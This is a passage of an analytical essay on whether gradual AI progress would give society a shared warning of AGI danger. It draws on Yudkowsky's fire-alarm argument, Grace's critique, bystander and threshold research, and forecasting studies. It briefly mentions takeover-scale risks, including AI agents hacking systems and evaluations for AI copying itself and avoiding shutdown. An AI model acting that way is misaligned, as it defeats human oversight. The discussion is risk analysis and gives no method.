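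Gradual release can also warn the public only about systems the public gets to see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that experience with a new model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But only a limited group inside the company had used the model, so OpenAI learned from it first, and everyone else had to rely on what the company chose to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. This may well be the responsible way to handle dangerous systems, but it also means the public sees new abilities late and perhaps several at a time.

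Nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, Pachocki worried that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He expected "capability jumps" at least as large as those of the previous three years, although these would not be discontinuities in the usual sense if they continued the recent trend. He plainly did not think gradual release had been enough, and he called for developers to slow down and governments to coordinate. But his concern does not show that gradual release has failed, since people might have been even less prepared without it.

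### When institutions set the pace

People might have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find better ways to run them.

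The Korea Times column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point using the Manhattan Project. It reports that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. If brilliant people needed factories on that scale to build a bomb, a brilliant AI may also need things that are slow to build and hard to hide.

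Responding to AI also requires people and organisations to change, so a government that takes ten years to make good use of AI may take ten years to regulate it. Slow institutions therefore help only if they delay the danger more than the response. Pachocki gives a reason to doubt that they will. He thinks AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, even if not in all, and that agents able to break into most computer systems could affect much of the world without a physical body. Such an AI could be dangerous before hospitals and offices had reorganised to use it.

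Slow institutions also weaken the LessWrong commenter's expectation that large economic effects would warn people. If organisations adopt AI slowly, those effects come long after the abilities that cause them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in many fields a technology spreads decades after its invention. In a McKinsey survey cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, only 37% of respondents in 2026 said that AI was contributing to their operating profits. AI was changing the work of AI researchers much faster. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours because AI agents now solved many of the problems colleagues used to bring.

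If AI becomes dangerous only as society adopts it, people may well have time to respond, and they will see what is happening from its effects on the economy. But there may be very little economic evidence until late if AI becomes dangerous in the laboratory or on the internet. Progress could be gradual in either case.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning that it is beginning to automate its own development, rather than count on warnings to appear by themselves. In their first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the AI agents wrote. They also think that most existing tests of self-improvement measure tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI has advanced much faster. Others might not accept the results of this programme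 as an alarm, but tests repeated over years of gradual progress would at least give people a record to argue from.

### From noticing AI to agreeing on the danger

Everyone in this debate can agree that gradual progress would make society notice AI. But people can notice AI without thinking it dangerous, or worry only about jobs. They can also fear losing control of AI while believing that hardly anyone else does. Yudkowsky's alarm requires people to share the belief that losing control of AI is a danger, and to know that they share it. The gradualists need this, or some substitute, to happen before the point of no return.

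The column in The Korea Times accepts that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. It still rejects the fear that such systems could come to control everything, arguing that AI is strongest where feedback is quick and clear, and that much of the world is not like that. Better results in mathematics are as consistent with this view as with the opposite one.

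Public attention can also produce irritation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns had taken over public debate about AI that September, as they had at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. Sinha regards the fear of rogue machines as a panic, matched only by the hype about AI, and thinks that both direct public concern to the wrong places. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* is about a different serious danger, which comes from the millions of models and agents already in use and spreading through everyday life in ways that are "largely invisible and poorly governed". A government that responded to this concern would be acting on AI, though not necessarily on the danger Yudkowsky has in mind.

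Influential people also don't always follow the evidence as the LessWrong commenter expects. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how several leading left-wing American magazines came to agree that language models merely predict words and understand nothing. Some people on the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders, are exceptions. But the process the commenter describes, in which people take their views from those around them, can spread dismissal as easily as concern. Different groups may then settle on different views, with each group seeing its own as common sense.

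Further progress may not bring these groups together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They also suggest that people who moved towards their position because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood that position. It never depended on models being weak, so stronger models do not refute it.

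These examples come from a few writers and cannot show where public opinion as a whole will end up. They do show that the gradualists must also assume that evidence will bring people to agree about this danger in particular. Smooth progress makes agreement easier because it gives people longer to argue and more evidence to examine. The common-knowledge claim is therefore stronger if takeoff is discontinuous, but it doesn't require discontinuity unless attention must lead to agreement, and none of the arguments for waiting establishes that. Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, accepts that there may be no alarm.

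Smooth progress could also let people agree in advance on what level of capability should count as an alarm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds could serve as a fire alarm if everyone agreed beforehand to stop and check on reaching one. They would be much harder to use if capability jumped past several at once. For now, this is one company's proposal, and OpenAI says that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether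 rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

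## Why people in groups ignore a danger they can see

Gradual progress gives people more signs of danger to notice. Yudkowsky thinks people can notice these signs and still do nothing, because each person takes a cue from everyone else's outward calm. His main evidence is a 1968 experiment in which the apparent danger grew gradually.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in questionnaires in a small room, and after a few minutes let white smoke in through a wall vent. They watched through a one-way mirror and ended the experiment if nobody had left to report the smoke within six minutes of noticing it. Some students were alone, some were with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke, and the rest were in groups of three students, none of whom knew the smoke was staged.

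Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with actors. Among the eight groups of three, someone reported it in only three groups, or 38%. If each person in a group had kept a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, regardless of the others, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Of the 24 people in these groups, one reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and two more did so later.

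The result with the actors is more dramatic, but Grace finds it unsurprising, since it is often sensible to give some weight to two people who seem sure that nothing is wrong. The result with the groups of three is more worrying, because people took reassurance from others who knew no more than they did.

In Yudkowsky's example, smoke gradually filled the room, and most of the students stayed seated even after they had started to cough. This part of his argument therefore doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

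The experiment lasted only six minutes, though, and people may behave differently over several years. The students were mostly strangers with a task to finish, and they could not look anything up, ask a friend or come back to the question the next day. Over years, people talk in private, scientists measure the danger, and someone who acted early may turn out to have been right. Time can also make people less likely to respond, since they may get used to the danger, and those who have publicly dismissed it have a reputation to protect. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

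Latané and Darley found that people often failed to act in an experiment with no fire alarm, but they did not test whether an alarm would have made them act. Yudkowsky's claim that it would comes from everyday experience.

### From the laboratory to the street

Research on bystanders began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when the press reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. That story was at least partly wrong. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the police file records that some bystanders had tried to help. But the experiments the story inspired have held up well. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less when others are present, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, which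 is modest but clear. The difference was smaller when the emergency was dangerous, when the other bystanders were real participants and not passive actors, and when they were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues attribute the smaller difference in dangerous emergencies to people recognising them faster and more clearly.

These experiments mostly measure whether each individual helps, but a victim cares whether anyone does. A large group can be safer than a small one even if each member is less likely to act. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, that larger groups are less likely to act "not just individually, but collectively", which is true of the smoke experiment but not in general. Stalder re-analysed a 1981 review of bystander studies and found that when communication between bystanders was restricted, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one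 person, and their chances rose with the size of the group. When bystanders could communicate fully, group size made no difference.

Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, if only with a calming gesture or by comforting the victim, though on average fewer than four of about 16 bystanders did so. The odds that someone would help rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander.

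The street footage is good news about AGI only if AGI's dangers become about as obvious as a street fight, and Yudkowsky predicts that they won't. The footage looks bad for his argument because a whole society contains far more than 16 people, and some of them will be brave. But anyone can recognise a fight, whereas smoke may be steam. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, cites camera research in which the likelihood of intervention did not depend on how dangerous the incident was. Perhaps people respond more to how clear an emergency is than to how dangerous it is. One or two people can also break up a fight, while one or two worried researchers cannot stop the world from building AGI.

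### Embarrassment and misread calm

Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room combines two explanations. The first is that people suspect a fire but don't want to look frightened. The second, called pluralistic ignorance, is that people see everyone else looking calm and conclude that the smoke is probably nothing, without realising that the others are only trying to look calm and are making the same mistake.

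Latané and Darley leaned towards the explanation that the students had misread the smoke. When interviewed, those who had stayed put all said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. Grace does not think the interviews rule out embarrassment, since someone who badly wants not to seem scared may well convince himself that the smoke is steam.

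People may also leave the problem to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard a person in another room having what sounded like a seizure. On average, those who thought nobody else could hear it took less than a third as long to react as those who thought four others could. Participants could not see or be seen by the supposed others, so they had no calm faces to misread and no audience. PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect* describes a newer experiment in which people decided privately whether to give up points to help someone. They became less generous as the number of possible helpers rose from one to three to five. Better evidence of danger would not fix this, because people can be certain that something is wrong and still expect others to deal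 with it.

Better evidence should eventually overcome embarrassment. Suppose that running from a false alarm costs a person *E* in embarrassment, and staying in a real fire costs *L*. Someone who thinks the probability of fire is *p* will leave when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently *p* > *E*/(*E* + *L*).

As the smoke thickens, *p* rises until it passes this level. Embarrassment therefore delays action but doesn't prevent it, and the response claim depends on whether the delay is longer than the time available. The delay may be much longer for AGI than for a fire, because a person who walks out of a burning building escapes, while a person who speaks up about AI suffers the full embarrassment and lowers the danger only slightly.

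Pluralistic ignorance is different, because other people's calm can become more reassuring as the evidence of danger grows. Suppose a woman sitting with two calm companions sees smoke that, on its own, would make her think a fire was as likely as not. She assumes that each companion would stay calm one time in three if there were a fire, and always if there weren't. Treating them as independent judges, she multiplies her even odds by 1/3 twice, which gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of fire. Then the smoke thickens until, on her own, she would put the chance at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. But she now assumes that each companion would stay calm only one time in ten if smoke this thick came from a real fire. Both are still calm, so her odds are 9 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 9 to 100, and her estimate of the chance of fire falls to about 8%, even though her own evidence is nine times stronger.

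Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly treats her companions' calm as an independent judgement when they are partly copying her. The numbers are invented, and with different ones the thicker smoke would outweigh their calm. The example still shows how a group can stay calm while the evidence of danger grows.

A sudden event may break this kind of deadlock more easily than a gradual one. Latané and Darley observed that people gave a slight start when they noticed the smoke. If everyone is startled at the same moment, they can see that the others are worried before anyone has time to hide it. When smoke drifts in, people notice it at different times, and each looks up to find the others still writing. Pluralistic ignorance may therefore be a bigger problem if AI progress is smooth than if it comes in jumps that everyone can see. This is speculation from a laboratory detail, but it goes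 against the assumption that Yudkowsky's social argument is weaker without jumps.

However, pluralistic ignorance is fragile because it depends on nobody looking worried, and people have openly worried about AI for years. Grace thinks the smoke-filled room is a poor model of most public problems for this reason. Anyone urging others to stop worrying about looking scared has already openly treated the danger as real, and joining that person is much easier than going first.

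### Do fire alarms work as Yudkowsky thinks?

Grace also doubts that real fire alarms do what Yudkowsky says they do. A filmed rerun of the smoke experiment included a ringing smoke alarm. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the one surrounded by passive actors stayed put, despite the alarm. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and many grew more and more nervous. They left quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert has said that diners there could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish their meals. (Grace isn't sure how well supported this explanation is.)

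These are anecdotes, but they cause a problem for the idea that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one cannot be sure that everyone else thinks it is time to leave, let alone that everyone is sure that everyone else thinks so. Strictly speaking, that rules out common knowledge. In practice, people may only need to feel fairly confident that nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

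Grace's own guess is that alarms mainly alert people who haven't noticed the fire, often because they are asleep. They can also help people who have noticed it, in several ways:

- An alarm is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A person who gets up because of an alarm looks more reasonable than one who gets up because of a faint smell.
- In schools and dormitories, an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave, so leaving is obedience and not a sign of fear.
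- The noise is unbearable, which gives even the least frightened person a reason to go outside.
- People may have told one another beforehand that they would leave if the alarm rang.

Most of these can work gradually, without a single event that persuades everybody at once. People can more easily argue that "AI seems scary to me" with each impressive system they can point to, and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gives a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction makes it easier still.

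According to Grace, concern usually builds through conversation. For example, someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and says it might be smoke, a third gets up to look, and a fourth mentions the dry grass in the next room. Each person reveals a little worry, sees how the others react, and then either reveals a little more or drops it. Concern can also fade this way. Grace was once with colleagues in a city square when they heard an extremely loud bang. They joked about bombs, but nobody started a serious discussion and the subject changed, while she quietly kept investigating on her phone.

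She thinks that public concern about larger dangers, such as the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, has also grown without an alarm. Once a few people have spoken up early, those who are worried may form a group with its own loyalties, whose members get more approval from one another than ridicule from outsiders. Being afraid is then no longer embarrassing, at least within the group. But people on the other side may now be embarrassed to show fear, because it would make them look like they belong to the wrong group.

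Grace is not convinced that fear of looking scared is the main problem. She finds it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, to correct a professor's equation in front of the class, or to be the first to dance. She expects that if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, it would be just as hard to walk out of a room where everyone else was filling in questionnaires. All of these involve standing out from a group, and perhaps seeming to ask the group to follow. If that is right, saying "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious" should make it easier to leave, even though it admits to fear. She also questions whether the group is the one making the mistake. Three people have more information than one, and the experimenters' smoke was harmless, so the lone student who rushes off to report it may be the one who overreacts.

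This last doubt is weaker than it sounds. Groups do have more information if their members share it, but the students in the smoke-filled room hardly shared any. Those who sat still were right that there was no fire, but only by luck, which is little reason to sit still in a real one.

### An alarm is something people build

The part of Grace's critique most useful for the question of discontinuous takeoff is about where alarms come from. Fire alarms work because people designed a detector, connected it to a siren, and taught one another from childhood what the sound means. Without that preparation, a siren would be another strange noise to argue about. Yudkowsky, however, writes as though an alarm for AGI would be an AI development so striking that nobody could deny what it meant. Grace suggests that "Stephen Hawking now says AI is a problem" was more like a fire alarm than any computer's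 feat of game-playing, because it changed the social situation and let somebody else take responsibility for the judgement.

She therefore proposes building a fire alarm for AGI. People would choose measurable benchmarks ahead of time, get recognised authorities to agree on what each would mean and which precautions should follow, and publish how far away each one is. Companies could also appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who could order a project to stop. It helps to write such rules early and away from the danger, because people can then enforce them without having to look frightened, as a dean does by requiring students to leave a dormitory whenever the alarm rings.

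Someone could accept nearly all of this and still agree with Yudkowsky. If alarms exist only where people have paid to build them, and nobody has built one for AGI, then there is no fire alarm for AGI. Grace explains why it is missing, but its absence is just as much of a problem. Concern that spreads through conversation may also be too slow or too weak. Chernobyl, the *Challenger* disaster and the response to COVID-19 are reasons not to rely on people to coordinate in time without a better mechanism.

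The COVID-19 example doesn't quite fit. By the spring of 2020 nearly everyone knew about the pandemic and knew that everyone else did, so whatever went wrong after that was not due to a lack of common knowledge. But the reply is right that Grace's past cases show only that people *can* respond without an alarm. She would probably agree. She describes the usual process of building concern as "arguably" unhealthy, and in a footnote says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that a coordinated response will come too late.

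Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what a person should do on learning that there is no alarm. Yudkowsky says to act now, because anyone who doesn't will wait forever. Grace says to keep weighing the evidence, correct for a likely bias towards doing nothing, and make it easier for others to speak. Neither recommendation depends on whether AI improves in jumps.

### When private worry becomes public

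Concern that builds through conversation can build unevenly. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

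If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Although the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens who looked on while one troublemaker broke a window.

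Granovetter meant the model to cover many choices besides rioting, including whether bystanders help. It can also describe people deciding whether to say openly that AGI is an urgent danger. As they become more worried in private, they need less company before they will speak, so their thresholds fall. Suppose that in the second crowd, growing evidence lowers everybody's threshold by 0.1 a year. For nine years one person speaks and 99 say nothing, though all are becoming more worried. In the tenth year, the two thresholds that started at 2 reach 1. Those two people join, three speakers are enough to bring in the next person, and soon all 100 are speaking.

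Large populations can behave the same way. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* of the population is speaking now, the share speaking at the next step is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the table, thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and nobody is speaking at first. The average threshold then falls as people grow more worried.

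| Average threshold | Share who end up speaking openly |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost nobody |
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 22% | 2.6% |
| 21% | almost everybody |

Most of the growth in private worry has hardly any public effect, and then a very small further increase has an enormous one. If the point of no return comes while the average is still 22%, almost no one will have spoken up, despite years of rising concern, but if it comes slightly later, nearly everyone will have. It would be hard to tell from public statements alone which of these was about to happen.

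The model partly supports Yudkowsky, since it produces the long public calm he predicts even when evidence builds smoothly and AI makes no jump. But it also produces sudden agreement without a jump or any special event to serve as an alarm, so people who have ignored a danger for twenty years may be very close to taking it seriously. The response claim follows from the model only if the tipping point comes after the point of no return, and the model gives no reason to expect that.

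The single missing person in Granovetter's example also matters less than it seems. Granovetter assumes people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act somewhat unpredictably, so that a person whose threshold isn't quite met may join anyway. At one of the noise levels they use, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one other person acting has about a 45% chance of joining at each step, compared with zero in Granovetter's model. Small gaps between thresholds then no longer make much difference, and the outcome depends more on how strongly the group as a whole wants to act. A little randomness can even start action in a group where everyone is waiting for someone else, and this effect is stronger in larger groups.

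In a society of millions, then, agreement about AGI could easily fail because most people's thresholds are still too high, as in the upper rows of the table, but it is unlikely to fail for lack of one brave person. If randomness were added to the table's example, the change would come at a lower level of worry but would still be sudden.

The square in Granovetter's example is also simpler than a society, because everyone in it can see everyone else. In a society, people mostly respond to those they know, and Granovetter notes that these connections can matter more than individual preferences. AI researchers, government ministers and voters may therefore reach agreement at quite different times. The model also leaves out people who become less willing to speak as the crowd grows, as Grace expects of people who dislike the group that is already worried. Finally, it assumes that thresholds keep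 falling, which will happen only if each new advance in AI makes people more worried than before.

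## Why each new sign of AGI stays open to dispute

Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that each advance in AI will worry people more than the last. When a machine does something impressive, people learn about both how capable AI has become and how hard the task was, so they can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. If he is right, signs of AGI will be ambiguous even to someone who judges them alone, without being misled by other people's calm.

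### The first feats to fall

AI enthusiasts have long complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it. Yudkowsky thinks the people who withdraw the label have a point. Nobody knows beforehand how much thought a task requires, or how easily a program can do it without that thought. The first impressive tasks that machines do will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

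Some people had expected that a computer would need real progress towards AGI to beat the world chess champion. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used methods that hardly carried over to anything else. People learned much more about chess, which turned out not to need general intelligence, than about AI. Yudkowsky saw more general progress in DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to one game, and he concluded that existing methods would go further than he had thought.

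But he admitted that anyone could argue that Go had been easier than expected, and people did dispute what the win meant. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in 2020 that the credit belonged to the engineers who had framed the problem. He added that AlphaZero, a successor that learned world-class Go in a few hours, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his article and rebuts most of its points. Two well-informed people thus drew nearly opposite lessons from the same achievement about how general the method was.

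The selection effect can be large. Suppose experts rate 100 tasks as equally hard, at 100 points on some scale, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 points. AI's general ability rises smoothly from zero, and it succeeds at each task once its ability reaches that task's true difficulty. The easiest task will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations easier than the experts thought, so the first success comes when AI's ability is about 50. Anyone who judges AI's ability by the experts' rating of that task will think it is about twice as high as it is.

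### Many small successes

The same example shows how smooth progress could weaken Yudkowsky's argument. When AI's ability reaches 80, it will have managed about 16 of the hundred tasks, and at 100 it will have managed about half. Someone who counts the successes instead of focusing on the first can estimate AI's ability fairly accurately, because the results on a hundred tasks can't all be flukes.

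They can all be misleading for the same reason, though. Suppose half the variance in the experts' errors comes from one mistake that affects every task, such as underestimating how much easier an exam is for a machine that has read most of the internet. The variance of the average error over *n* tasks is then 200 + 200/*n*. With one task the standard deviation is √400, or 20 points, and with a hundred it is √202, or about 14.2. The other 99 tasks reduce the standard deviation by less than a third, and no number of further tasks would bring it below 14.1.

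Both possibilities fit what people know about current AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, warns that models can often answer multiple-choice questions by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. It also describes leading systems that pass professional exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer PhD-level science questions, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. One system that does all these things is much harder to explain away as a collection of separate tricks, and Etzioni's complaint that engineers had to build each AI by hand for a narrow task no longer applies to the leading models. The selection argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2017, mainly because AI has become more general.

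But a long run of small advances can also widen disagreement. Suppose there are ten, and one person thinks each is 1.6 times as likely to happen if AGI is near as if it isn't, while another puts the ratio at 1.05. After any single advance, it would be hard to say who was right. But the ratios multiply, so if both people started with odds of 1 to 100 that AGI was near, ten advances raise the first person's odds by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, to slightly better than even. The second person's odds rise by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, which leaves the chance below 2%. Both reasoned consistently from the same evidence, but they now disagree far more than when they began.

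People can also miss the accumulating evidence if they ask whether each advance proves that AGI is near, correctly answer no, and then forget about it. A single jump that was 110 times as likely if AGI was near as if it was not would be harder to dismiss this way, although people could also dispute how to interpret it.

### Signs that people named in advance

If people say beforehand which tasks would count as signs of AGI, they should find it harder to decide afterwards that those tasks were easy. The record of such predictions is mixed.

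The panellist who told Yudkowsky that AI would stay below 80% on Winograd schemas for two years was right. In early 2019, when the two years were about up, OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the best score for a language model from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. Later that year, researchers at Etzioni's institute reported that models had reached about 90% on versions of the test. They questioned whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting biases in the test sentences, and built a harder test. People who worried about AI also discounted the schemas. One commenter on the rebuttal to Etzioni wrote that human-level accuracy on them would be much less impressive than passing a Turing test run by an expert in tripping up machines, because a rigid format is easier to game.

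In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Etzioni, a sceptic, thought that a machine able to pass it would be no early warning, because human-level AI would already have arrived. Yudkowsky, a pessimist, had taken much the same view. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time. The result did not settle whether AGI had arrived, and a longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass.

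People still disagreed in 2026 about how close AGI was. Pachocki thought machines were starting to overtake people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was not certain that most of its members would agree, even by 2100, that AGI existed. AI's abilities are uneven, so people on either side can find examples to support their view. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that excelled at expert-level mathematics but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

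This extends Yudkowsky's argument in a way he did not foresee. He allowed that a running AGI might itself be an alarm. But if abilities arrive one at a time, there may be no single day on which AGI starts to run, and people can keep arguing about whether it has. A sudden leap from weak AI to AGI would be much easier to recognise. In this respect, smooth progress makes the common-knowledge claim more likely to be true.

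The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, provided a clearer test. In late 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is about as good as such tests get, because two opponents in the takeoff debate had recorded their forecasts in advance. Yet the result was only about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by roughly 2 to 1. The result was also evidence about the speed of progress, not about danger.

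### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni's 2020 article came close to what Yudkowsky said nobody had provided, a list of events to wait for and a view on how much time they would leave. (He named Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark as his opponents, and did not mention Yudkowsky.) He called the events canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. There were four, and by late 2026 they were in different states:

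- **AI formulates its own learning problems.** It would have to decide what it needs to learn, collect examples and make use of feedback. AI agents now carry out a good deal of work in AI laboratories, but they did badly in Kapoor and colleagues' first test of open-ended research.
- **Cars drive themselves as well as people do.** Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, though only within limited areas.
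- **AI does the work of a doctor.** This includes interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting colleagues. Models pass medical licensing exams, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.
- **AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic.** Anyone could have one with ChatGPT from the end of 2022.

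Of Etzioni's four canaries, or warning signs, the one for conversation has appeared, and people can reasonably argue about the other three. Etzioni never said how many had to appear, or who would decide. Within eight months of the article, he had moved on to discussing GPT-3 and a better version of the Turing test in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Revising a flawed test is sensible, but it also means that a list of warnings can change before anybody has acted on it.

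Etzioni expected that a dead canary, his term for a warning sign, would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* points out that he chose the canaries because they would show that human-level AI was near, so he could hardly count on a long wait afterwards. Preparation might also take many years, and the rebuttal compares his plan to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic has begun to spread. Both objections can apply even if AI advances gradually, provided that the work takes longer than the warning allows.

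### What would change forecasters' minds

People may disagree about signs of AGI because nobody has found the right ones. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, describes an attempt to find them. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events in general, and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and in the effective altruism community.

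They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

The institute also asked them to find cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would listen to a demonstration, while the lack of one would worry the concerned group less. Yet the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close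 only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

A sign might still convince the sceptics, because the 5% is an average over what might happen. But people with very low estimates can't consistently expect to see a sign that would change their minds. Suppose some discovery would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20%. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, so the sceptic can think the discovery no more than 0.0012/0.2, or 0.6%, likely. Any sign strong enough to raise the sceptics' estimates close to the other group's would therefore surprise them, and they would not plan for it. It could still happen, and they might then respond to it.

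The institute found that progress in many AI capabilities, and AI's economic effects over the next few years, were not strong cruxes. Both groups already gave AI roughly a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, with the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. A smooth rise in test scores up to 2030 would fit either view.

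One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. If opinion spreads as it does in Granovetter's model, ambiguous evidence will change minds much more slowly than it would if each person judged it alone.

The figures also mean different things to different people. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* compares the problem to a die with a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every face that could have one will say 4/6. They have the same information, and they will agree only if they learn what is on the hidden faces. Seeing an AI get better at mathematics may not tell them much about those faces.

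The institute chose the twenty-two participants because they disagreed, so they are not a sample of the public, or even of experts. It is also not unusual for such collaborations to end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars in various fields who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI study has since appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), which again presents it as a test of the limits of this method.

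AI has since advanced faster than forecasters expected. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that an institute's September 2025 follow-up to its own earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI then achieved. That is good reason to trust their timelines less. But if the groups were not divided over capabilities, even a large surprise about capabilities may do little to bring them to agree about the danger.

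### The evidence dilemma

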